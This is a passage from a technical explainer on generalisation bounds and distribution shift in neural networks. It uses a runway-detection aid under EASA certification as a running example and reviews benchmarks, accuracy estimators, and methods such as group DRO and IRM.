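A common solution is to train the prior on part of the data and calculate the bound on the rest. Picard-Weibel and colleagues object that the prior then already generalises well, and the posterior hardly differs from it. In 13 of 14 published cases, a plain test-set bound gave a better guarantee than the PAC-Bayes certificate. They consider Lotfi's prior more informative because it does not depend on the data, but they credit the result to compression rather than PAC-Bayes.

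In a 2023 paper, Gastpar and colleagues proved a more general limit. When a model has enough parameters to fit any labels, no bound calculated only from the training set and the learned model can be tight for every possible data distribution. Roughly, the same training set and the same network could arise whether the labels follow a real pattern or are random, and a bound that is valid in both cases must be loose in the first. A tight bound therefore requires an assumption about the data distribution, such as that its patterns are simple.

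This contradicts Wilson less than it may seem to, because a preference for short descriptions is such an assumption. If that assumption is wrong for the runway task, a compression bound remains valid but becomes loose. The team would at least find out, because its network would not compress well.

### Recent bounds that borrow extra data

Several bounds from 2026 avoid counting parameters by comparing the network with something easier to analyse. Bazinet and colleagues train a simpler surrogate model h alongside the network f. Since f can be wrong only where h is wrong or where the two disagree,

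error of f ≤ error of h + rate of disagreement between f and h.

A compression or PAC-Bayes bound limits the error of the surrogate h, and the team can estimate how often h disagrees with the original network from images without labels. The surrogate can also be a model that depends on only a small part of the training set. If it used 1,000 of the 100,000 training images, its error on the other 99,000 would estimate its true error with a margin of about 17 percentage points. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to image networks and to two language models that classify product reviews, without changing the original networks' training.

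Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, use the network's own internal description of each image. They divide the training data into five parts and train five extra networks, each without one part. A nearest-neighbour classifier then labels each left-out image by a vote among the training images with the most similar descriptions. The error of the final network is at most the sum of three rates:

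- how often the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong
- how often it disagrees with the extra network
- how often the extra network disagrees with the final one

Each error rate also needs a margin for chance. For one 18-layer network, the upper bound on error was 8.0 percentage points above the test error on CIFAR-10. For a 50-layer network, the proven upper bound was 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes.

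These are good results for this kind of bound, but they rely on held-out data. Counting the extra network's own errors on the held-out images, without the nearest-neighbour step, should give a tighter bound. The nearest-neighbour step is more useful for diagnosis. When Göring and colleagues prevented similar images from having similar descriptions, the network still fitted its training data perfectly but no longer generalised. This suggests that having similar descriptions for similar images helps to cause good generalisation.

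For practical use, held-out testing is still better than theoretical bounds. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data.

### What an aircraft maker can submit

EASA acknowledges in its guidance that bounds for large models are often too loose unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data, though sharper bounds may become available. Until then, it accepts bounds that applicants obtain during testing and that do not depend on the model's complexity. The runway team could therefore meet EASA's Objective LM-04 with the margin on its test score.

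Under a further objective, LM-14, applicants should verify the expected bounds using the test set. This makes sense for a bound calculated from training data. If the bound comes from the test set, checking it against the same images is circular, and applicants would need a second independent set.

The MLEAP project also tried several bounds in practice. Galibert and colleagues report that the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks, which gave them confidence that performance on the test data would persist. For deep networks, the results were inconclusive. The bounds also behaved differently across architectures, so a conclusion drawn from one method did not carry over easily. Galibert and colleagues recommend adding other evidence, such as simulations and conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

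The classical theory probably works best for small networks trained on simulated data. A collision-avoidance team can simulate a billion encounters, far more than the number of landings the runway team could photograph. But the bound would apply to simulated encounters, not to real traffic.

### The missing shift gap

Every bound in this section assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the distribution on which the network will be evaluated. EASA's guidance describes the error outside the training sample as the expected operational error, which makes this assumption easy to overlook. The two errors are equal only if operating conditions match the training distribution.

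In the earlier day-and-night example, even a perfect bound would apply only to the 1.45% error on the training distribution, not to the 5.5% error in the airline's fleet.

Correlation between images weakens the bound even without a distribution shift. With 500 images from each of 200 airports and the same correlation as in the earlier test-set example, the 100,000 training images carry about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. Using this smaller number in the compression bound gives only a rough estimate, but it raises the margin for a 1,000-byte file from 17 points to about 119.

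Unlabelled images do not solve the problem either. The runway team could collect them cheaply on airline flights and measure how often its network disagrees with a surrogate. But the bound on the surrogate's error would still come from the camera aircraft's images. If the surrogate also fails at night, both models could produce the same wrong outlines.

Göring and colleagues state that their method extends to distribution shift, and they report bounds for ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs made to replicate the ImageNet test set. However, they used labelled ImageNet-V2 images both to build the nearest-neighbour classifier and to measure its error, so they did not transfer a guarantee from one distribution to the other. The margin is 5.5 points instead of 2.2, probably mostly because they had fewer images for evaluation, although they attribute the increase to the harder setting.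 They kept 2,000 of the 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images for evaluation, and with that many images their formula gives a margin of about 5.5 points at that error rate, with or without a shift.

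## Measuring and predicting the loss of accuracy under distribution shift

Bounds on the generalisation gap do not cover the shift gap, so the runway team has to measure the shift gap with labelled images from new conditions. Without these labels, it can only try to predict the loss of accuracy from other evidence.

### Holding out whole airports, hospitals or years

The easiest measurement uses data the team already has. Putting all of an airport's images in either the training set or the test set prevents leakage, and also shows how well the network does at airports it has not seen. A hospital group can split its data by hospital in the same way. Splitting by date, for example by training on images up to 2024 and testing on images from 2025, can show the effect of gradual changes such as new types of runway light.

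Researchers often use leave-one-domain-out testing, in which they train a model on all the sources but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each source. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) applies this to PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. With ordinary training on the other three styles, accuracy was 93.2% on photographs, 66.0% on paintings, 51.8% on cartoons and 37.6% on sketches. The average, 62.2%, is a poor guide to accuracy on photographs or sketches. All these scores are probably lower than they could be, because the experiment trained only the last part of the network.

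Suppose the runway network has error rates of 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 14% at five held-out airports. The average is 4%, about 2.5 points above the 1.45% error on the training distribution. The standard error of that average is also about 2.5 points if each airport counts as one observation. The team would learn more from finding out what is unusual about the fifth airport than from the average.

A split can reveal only differences that exist within the dataset. If one aircraft filmed everything, holding out airports will not show the effect of a new camera. The runway team could still make the test harder by holding out every image with low sun and a wet surface. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, did something similar with 40 tabular datasets, using an automated search to cut out connected regions and testing models on the removed examples.

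Dimitriadis and colleagues call this diversity shift, where the test inputs come from an unseen region but the rule connecting inputs to labels is unchanged. In a correlation shift, a shortcut from the training data weakens or reverses. Holding out airports mostly tests for diversity shift. To test for correlation shift, the team needs images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as the earlier descents towards motorways.

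If the team uses the held-out airports to choose between networks, it needs other airports for the final test. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that validation scores for methods of correcting shortcuts were consistently much higher than the final test scores, and sometimes favoured the wrong settings. Some groups had only a handful of validation images. If a group has two images, a network that guesses between two answers gets both right a quarter of the time, so a search over 20 settings would produce about five networks that score perfectly on that group.

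### Benchmarks for distribution shift

Public benchmarks, some of which replicate an existing test set, show how large these losses can be. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5% for the best CIFAR-10 model and from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best ImageNet model.

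Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. Chance could account for only about one percentage point. Overfitting to the old test sets through repeated use should have hurt the newest models most, because their developers had tuned them longest, but those models tended to lose less accuracy and the ranking of models barely changed. The remaining explanation was a difference between the old and new distributions. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost the same as they had on the original ImageNet test set.

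Part of the difference came from the replication itself. The researchers had matched images by selection frequency, the share of paid workers who agreed that an image showed the named object. When only a few workers judge each image, a doubtful image can get a high share by luck, and a pool with many doubtful images will contain more of these errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, corrected for this and estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost on ImageNet remained unexplained. Anzaku et al. (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, mention another possible cause. The two sets may differ in how many images have several valid labels. The runway team could also mistake a change in labelling for a loss of accuracy if its annotators apply different rules to the new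 airports.

These scores are out of date. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues reported a model with about 91% accuracy on ImageNet and 84% on the replicated set, so the gap had shrunk to about 7 points.

Other benchmarks alter existing images by computer. ImageNet-C, from 2019, applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths. The original labels still apply, so developers don't have to label new images, and they can see how accuracy falls as the corruption gets stronger. Error scores are scaled so that AlexNet, a network from 2012, scores 100. A standard 50-layer network scored about 77 in 2019, and DINOv2 scored about 28 in 2023. But a fog filter leaves out some effects of real fog, such as the glow around approach lights.

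WILDS collects distribution shifts that occur in real use. In one task, networks identify animals in pictures from cameras at new locations. In another, Camelyon17, they find tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, where staff stain and scan the tissue differently. In a third, FMoW, networks trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 classify images from 2016 to 2018 and are scored on their accuracy in the region where they do worst. These tasks are closer to the runway team's problem, but a good score on one is weak evidence of accuracy under a different shift.

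### Accuracy on the line

If accuracy under shift followed from ordinary accuracy, the team could save itself much of this testing. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the two across more than 3,000 trained models. In many cases the points lay close to a straight line:

probit(accuracy under shift) ≈ a × probit(ordinary accuracy) + b

The probit function converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. When networks' accuracies on the original and shifted test data were plotted on this scale, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation for ImageNet and its replicated test set, and 98.4% for the satellite task. Changing a network's design, training time or amount of training data changed its accuracies, but they stayed on the line.

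Suppose a = 0.7 and b = 0 for the runway aid at new airports. A network with 95% ordinary accuracy would have 87.5% accuracy at the new airports, and one with 99% would have 94.8%. Reducing the ordinary error by a factor of five, from 5% to 1%, would reduce the error at the new airports only from 12.5% to 5.2%. The team would need labelled images from those airports to find a and b.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line appears. Each class is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and a linear classifier separates the two clouds. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. With so many dimensions, that direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so the movement has little effect and the line has slope α/γ. This result depends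 on the direction of the shift being unrelated to what the classifier learned.

### When higher test scores stop helping

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data did not hold for Camelyon17. Models with 95% accuracy on data from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on data from a new hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied this task more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks with different random seeds and retrained the last layer of each 100 times, varying the seed and training time. For nearly all ten, longer training raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, but the pattern became obvious when they forced the classifiers to rely on different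 features. They also found inverse relationships between the two kinds of accuracy, to different extents, in four of five other datasets.

Earlier researchers could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers with the longest training and plotted all ten networks together, the falling pattern disappeared. They distinguish five patterns, which call for different responses from the runway team:

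| Pattern across networks, as ordinary accuracy rises | Explanation from Teney and colleagues | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under shift rises too | Mild shift | Improve ordinary accuracy |
| Ordinary accuracy is the same, accuracy under shift varies | Networks rely on different features that fit the training data equally well | Choose networks with labelled images from the new conditions |
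| Accuracy under shift is always low | Severe shift | Collect new data or narrow the ODD |
| No clear trend | As in the second row, but with a task that is harder to learn | Test each network under the shift |
| Accuracy under shift falls | Training rewards features that mislead in use | Accept some loss of ordinary accuracy |

Wrong labels can also reverse the usual positive relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which region predicted the label, after corrupting labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under shift. The relationship was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive when training stopped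 before the networks had memorised the noise. The noise was far heavier than in most real datasets, so the experiment doesn't show how often this reversal happens in practice.

To memorise a wrongly labelled image, a network has to use irrelevant details of that image. Suppose a classifier gives the correct answer a score of 1, but has picked up weights of 0.01 on irrelevant features. If a shift moves each of these features by 0.2 against the correct answer, 100 of them lower the score to 0.8, and the answer stays correct. With 1,000 of them, the score falls to −1 and the answer is wrong. More training data with the same share of wrong labels means more wrong labels to memorise, and in simulations by Sanyal and colleagues this reduced accuracy under shift even as accuracy on unshifted data improved.

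Strengthening a shortcut can raise a model's score on test data with the same bias while lowering it on unbiased data. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment on detecting buses and trucks that controlled how strongly colour was linked to class. When the strength of the link rose from 0.75 to 0.9, the truck score rose by 4.2% on test images with the same bias and fell by 21% on unbiased ones.

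In each of these cases, something that improves accuracy on the training distribution reduces it in use. The cloud model rules this out by assuming that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. In 2025 Salaudeen and colleagues argued that a benchmark with a strong line is therefore a poor test of whether networks rely on shortcuts, and that most popular benchmarks have one. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a related point about the satellite task, whose test images come from later years but do not reverse the correlations in the training data. The runway team can rely on a line only for the kind of shift used to fit it. If the team's audit found that the network uses the horizon, the team should expect the line to fail wherever the horizon is a misleading cue.

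### A bound that covers two distributions

Labels from new conditions are expensive, but an airline can supply unlabelled images cheaply. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved what such images can contribute for yes-or-no classifiers, such as one that reports whether an image contains a runway. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in a family H satisfies

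error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + ½d + 4√((2d_vc ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m) + λ

**The error on the training distribution** is the quantity that an ordinary held-out test estimates.

**The divergence d** measures how different the two collections of unlabelled images are, using the classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree at some rate on each collection, and ½d is the largest difference between the two rates over all pairs. If one pair disagrees on 2% of the camera aircraft's images and 12% of the airline's, ½d is at least 10 percentage points. In practice, researchers approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell the collections apart, much as in Name That Dataset.

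The square-root term allows for chance variation in the sampled images. In it, m is the number of unlabelled images in each collection and d_vc is the VC dimension of H. With a VC dimension of 10,000 and 100,000 images in each collection, the term comes to about 625 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous.

**The last term, λ,** is the lowest combined error that a single classifier in H can achieve:

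λ = minimum over h of [error on the training distribution + error in use]

As with the earlier surrogate models, the error of h in use is at most the error of h*, the classifier that achieves this minimum, plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most ½d higher in use than on the training distribution, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. The error of h in use is therefore at most its error on the training distribution plus ½d plus λ, which is the sum of the errors of h* on the two distributions. The square root appears because the team has to estimate d from a sample.

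One of the two error rates summed in λ is the error rate in use, so calculating λ requires labels from use. Unlabelled images cannot replace those labels, even if the right answer for a given image never changes. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show this with points on a line. The training examples lie at odd positions and are all labelled "no", while the examples in use lie at even positions and are all labelled "yes". Each classifier in H answers "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it.

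With 1,000 points of each kind, any stretch of the line contains almost equal numbers of both, so ½d is only 0.1 points. A threshold at one end of the line or the other labels either set perfectly, but no threshold works for both, so λ is 99.9%. If all the labels in use were "no" instead, λ would be zero, but the learner would receive the same data.

The runway team may reasonably assume that λ is small, because a person could outline runways in both collections by the same rules, but the team cannot confirm this from the images alone. A more flexible family H can make λ smaller, but it also increases the divergence. If H can fit any labels and the collections have no images in common, some pair of classifiers agrees on every training image and disagrees on every image from the airline, so ½d is 100 points.

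### Estimates from disagreement and confidence

One way to get a more useful number is to consider only the network in hand instead of every pair in H. In 2023 Rosenfeld and Garg proposed training a second network, the critic, to agree with the first on training images and disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. If the critic manages this, the training data leave many of the new answers open. Suppose the critic disagrees with the runway network on 2% of images from the training distribution and 11% of the airline's images. With 10,000 images of each kind, the upper estimate for the error in use is

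1.45% + (11% − 2%) + 2.7% ≈ 13.2%,

where the 2.7 points allow for chance at 95% confidence. This is well above the fleet's true error of 5.5% in the earlier example, but it isn't vacuous.

The method assumes that the critic disagrees with the network at least as much as the correct labels would. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tightens the estimate by giving less weight to disagreement on new images that resemble the training data. Like Rosenfeld and Garg, Mishra and Liu set λ to zero by assuming that one labelling rule holds everywhere. They say this assumption usually holds in practice, but it fails under concept shift.

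Another method trains several ordinary networks and counts how often their predictions agree. When the networks' accuracy on shifted data is linearly related to their accuracy on the original data, their agreement often follows the same line. A team can then estimate the line from unlabelled images and use it to predict accuracy on the shifted data.

Other estimators use confidence, the probability that a network assigns to its chosen answer. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, compare several of them. The simplest takes the average confidence on the new images as the estimated accuracy. Since networks are often overconfident, a second method takes the known accuracy on familiar images and subtracts the drop in average confidence between familiar and new images. A third, average thresholded confidence (ATC), sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar images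 below it equals the known error rate. For the runway network, 1.45% of familiar images would lie below the threshold. If 4% of the airline's images lie below it, the estimated error is 4%.

On a replicated CIFAR-10 test set, accuracy estimates from average thresholded confidence (ATC) were off by 1.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.8 points for plain average confidence. On Amazon product reviews with a changed mix of subgroups, ATC did worse than average confidence, with an error of 5.9 points compared with 3.7. Even the smallest of these errors is almost as large as the runway network's total error on its training distribution.

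### How well the estimates rank networks

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. They scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the models in the correct order of accuracy, 0 if its order is unrelated to the correct one, and −1 if its order is reversed. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if its correlation was above 0.7.

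| Dataset | What changes | Average correlation | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.75 | 9 of 10 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.71 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Synthetic corruption, strongest level | 0.58 | 4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Replicated test set | 0.57 | 5 |
| FMoW | Year and region of satellite images | 0.44 | 4 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.33 | 0 |
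| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.19 | 2 |
| CheXpert | Worst patient subgroup in chest X-rays | −0.25 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods work for synthetic corruption but generally fail under natural shifts. The results don't divide so neatly, because the methods did better with new backgrounds than on ImageNet-C, whose images are synthetically corrupted. The averages also include one method whose order was reversed on most datasets. Without it, the average for CIFAR-10-C would be 0.92.

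Shortcuts explain the failures better than whether the shift is synthetic or natural. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, most blond people in the training data are women. Networks trained on this data classify blond men as "not blond" with high confidence, so an estimator based on confidence counts these errors as correct answers. Yu and colleagues also tested each object category in PACS separately, which creates subgroups without a strong shortcut, and found average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

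Agreement between networks had the same weakness. It was among the best methods overall, but on Camelyon17 the correlation between its estimates and actual accuracy was −0.64. A hospital that chose the network with the highest estimated accuracy would probably have chosen a poor one.

Even a high rank correlation would not be enough for the runway team, because a method that overestimates every network's accuracy by 20 points still ranks the networks perfectly. The team can use these estimates to decide which images to label first, but not to show that the error rate is acceptable.

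### Are large pretrained models robust, or have they seen similar images?

Many developers now start from a model already trained on a huge collection of images. In 2021 Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. Without training on ImageNet's labels, it was as accurate on ImageNet as a standard 101-layer network, at about 76%. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored about 60% and the standard network about 25%.

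Further training on one task can remove some of this advantage. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained only on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 images, and found that accuracy dropped less on the replicated test set than the usual line predicts. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 were more accurate on both test sets, but their results fell on the usual line. For wildlife camera images, however, pretraining on ImageNet did change the line.

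CLIP may score well on sketches only because the web contains many sketches. In 2023 Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this explanation by removing images from a large web dataset until the rest were no more similar to the benchmark images than ImageNet's training images are. CLIP models trained on the remaining images lost accuracy on some benchmarks but still performed well overall, so near copies of the test images were not the main cause of CLIP's high scores.

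A later study by the same group removed whole styles from the training data. Models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renderings, so a large part of CLIP's apparent robustness came from seeing those styles in training. The two results are compatible, because a model may not need near copies of the test images but still seems to need examples of the same general kind.

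Pretraining does not remove the conflict between resisting shortcuts and accuracy on ordinary images either. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports an experiment with two models that answer questions about images. As the share of images with misleading shortcuts in the training set rose, both models became better at resisting kinds of shortcuts they had not seen, but less accurate on ordinary images.

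A pretrained model might help the runway aid if its training data included many wet runways at night, but web photographs rarely show a runway from the approach path. If the model's maker publishes the data, the team can search them for such images. The team should also test the model on landings filmed after its training data were collected, because those data may include online pictures of well-known airports.

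## Training a model to hold up under distribution shift

Once the runway team has measured the shift gap, it can try to shrink it by training the network differently. Every method assumes that something stays the same between the training distribution and the distribution met in use. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls these assumptions untestable. That is true if the team has only its training data, but in a real project it can often find other evidence, and some assumptions are much easier to check than others.

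### When only the mix of conditions changes

Divide the training images into groups, such as day and night. Let p_g be the share of images in group g and R_g(f) the average loss of network f on that group. Ordinary training (ERM) then has the objective

minimise over f: p₁R₁(f) + … + p_mR_m(f)

Reweighting makes each group count in training according to its expected share in use. In the earlier example, where the share of night images rises from 5% in training to 50% in use, each night image gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and each day image 0.50/0.95 = 0.53. The team can multiply the losses by these weights (upweighting), draw night images more often during training (upsampling), or discard day images until the two groups are in the expected proportion (subsetting). Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) use these names in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

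Reweighting works if the right answer for a given image stays the same between training and use, and if the training data includes every condition met in use. It reduces the effective sample size, here from 100,000 images to 19,000, because half of the total weight now rests on a few night images.

If the team doesn't know the future mix, it can use group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which needs the groups but not their shares:

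minimise over f: the largest of R₁(f), …, R_m(f)

The average loss over any mix of the groups is at most the loss on the worst group, so a low value protects against every mix. Suppose the team can choose between three networks and uses the error rate as the loss:

| Network | Day error | Night error | ERM (95% day) | Reweighted (50% day) | Group DRO (worst group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | **1.45%** | 5.5% | 10% |
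| B | 2% | 4% | 2.1% | **3.0%** | 4% |
| C | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | **3.5%** |

The team would choose A under ERM, B under reweighting and C under group DRO. C has the lowest overall error only if more than 75% of landings are at night, so an airline with half its landings by day would be better off with B. Group DRO can also lower accuracy on every other group to favour one on which no network could do well, such as images at the limit of visibility. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes one remedy, which is to subtract a baseline from each group's loss to allow for its difficulty.

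### Why group DRO needs a network that cannot fit everything

A large network can reach almost zero training loss on every group, which nearly minimises both the average loss and the worst-group loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed how much this matters in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using datasets that included Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water, and the smallest of the four groups has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. CelebA is a collection of faces in which few blond people are men.

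| Training | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, usual settings | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9% | 41.1% |
| ERM, strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 84.6% | 86.7% |

The penalty kept the networks from fitting every training image. As a result, ERM lost accuracy on the rare groups, but group DRO remained accurate on them. Average accuracy under group DRO with the penalty was 96.6% on Waterbirds and 93.5% on CelebA, about one point below ordinary ERM. Stopping training early had a similar effect to the penalty.

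Even with the penalty, the model generalised worse on small groups. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding an allowance of C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. The runway team's 5,000 night images would get an allowance 4.4 times as large as the one for its 95,000 day images. These methods do not help groups that the developer has not defined.

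### Several environments that share a stable rule

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to stop a model relying on shortcuts that ERM and group DRO can both leave in place. Its usual test is Colored MNIST, which *Fishr* (2021) describes in detail. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. The digit's colour agrees with the label for 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in another and 10% in the test environment.

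A classifier that uses only colour is right on 85% of the training images, so it beats one that uses shape under ERM. It also beats shape under group DRO if the groups are the two training environments, because its accuracy is 80% even in the worse one. In the test environment it is right 10% of the time. Defining the groups by colour and label would expose the problem, but only if someone already suspected colour.

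IRM makes use of the fact that colour is more reliable in one training environment than in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues split the network into Φ, which turns an image into features, and w, a classifier that turns the features into an answer:

minimise over Φ and w: R₁(w∘Φ) + … + R_E(w∘Φ)

subject to: in each of the E environments, no other classifier using the same features has a lower loss

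Colour fails this condition because the right level of confidence in it is 90% in one environment and 80% in the other. Shape passes, with 75% in both. Since the condition is hard to enforce exactly, the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise over Φ: sum over environments of [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

The slope is zero when slightly scaling all the network's scores up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The developer chooses λ, which sets the weight given to stability relative to accuracy.

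### The theoretical objection to IRM

A combination of unstable features can look stable if there are too few training environments. Suppose that horizon height and image brightness are equally noisy at every airport. At the first airport, horizon height favours the right answer by 2 units on average and brightness by 1. At the second, these values are swapped. The sum of the two features favours the right answer by 3 units at both airports, so it satisfies IRM's condition. But the sum will mislead the model at a new airport where both features are misleading. A third training airport where both values were 2 would have exposed the problem, because the sum there would be 4.

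Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved the general version in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. When images depend linearly on the underlying features, IRM finds the stable rule if there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise, it relies partly on unstable features. A photograph of an approach probably has far more unstable features than the team has airports to use as environments.

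For non-linear networks, they proved that some network almost satisfies IRM's objective and behaves almost perfectly in the training environments, yet gives the same answers as ERM on nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different environment. If the shortcut reverses in that environment, the network's accuracy there is close to zero. Similar results hold for several alternatives to IRM. The proof shows that such a network exists, but not whether training would find it. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports experiments on variants of Colored MNIST in which the practical version of IRM fails.

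Feature alignment assumes instead that the distribution of features should be the same in every environment, and methods such as CORAL and domain-adversarial training push the network towards this. This can cause errors when a class is more common in one environment than another. If 60% of the images from one airport contain a runway and 30% from another do, a network with identical feature distributions predicts a runway equally often at both, so its error rates at the two airports add up to at least 30%. Some versions align each class separately to avoid this. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) adds that a penalty for invariance can raise the training error, which lowers accuracy in both old and new conditions.

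Sometimes the labelling rule differs between environments, as when two hospitals define a disease differently. The model then does better if it is given the environment each image comes from. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tested this on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.3% with a small pretrained model, but stayed at 98.6% with a large version of CLIP.

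### Simulating the likely changes

Augmentation alters training images in ways that should leave the right answer unchanged. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as feature removal, because the network learns to ignore whatever the alterations vary. Random cropping moves the horizon in the image, so it would weaken the runway aid's horizon shortcut. The team has to know which feature to vary, and the alteration must not destroy evidence the network needs. Random recolouring would solve Colored MNIST, but it would harm a network that has to tell red approach lights from white ones.

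When the input is a short list of numbers, as in collision avoidance, developers can restrict the form of the model instead. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a model that adds up smooth effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs. On data from regions removed from the training set, it lost less performance than LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. The restriction should help only where the true relationship is also smooth.

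### DomainBed and what changed after it

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for generalising to new environments, but had tested them differently. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared benchmark of seven image datasets, and trained 45,900 networks. When they chose settings using images from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy, CORAL 67.2%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, probably because of a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning.

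Results vary more in more recent comparisons. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 86.4% for SAGM, which looks for networks whose loss barely rises when their weights change slightly. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* reports that its method beat ERM by 2 to 4 points when only the last part of the network was trained. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on photographs, ERM, IRM and the new method all scored about 95%.

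Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound and other signals. The best specialised method beat ERM by 66.6% to 65.6% at recognising sentiment, and by 78.2% to 69.9% at diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions. They call the improvements marginal, which seems too harsh for the 8.3-point gain on motor faults. But the ranking of methods changed with the task, and MBCD, the best at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, did slightly worse than ERM on motor faults. Networks trained on the new operating conditions diagnosed 99.9% of the motor faults correctly.

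### How fine-tuning can lose robustness

The largest change since DomainBed is the use of models such as CLIP as a starting point. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, and Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, compared methods on the same five DomainBed datasets, starting from similar CLIP models:

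| Further training | Teterwak and colleagues | Lyou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 69.0% |
| Last layer only | – | 75.7% |
| Whole network, ERM | 65.5% | – |
| Whole network, CORAL | 65.0% | – |
| MIRO | 75.0% | 73.7% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 78.6% |
| Fixed text anchors | – | 86.3% |
| Whole network, with images from the new environment | 86.8% | – |

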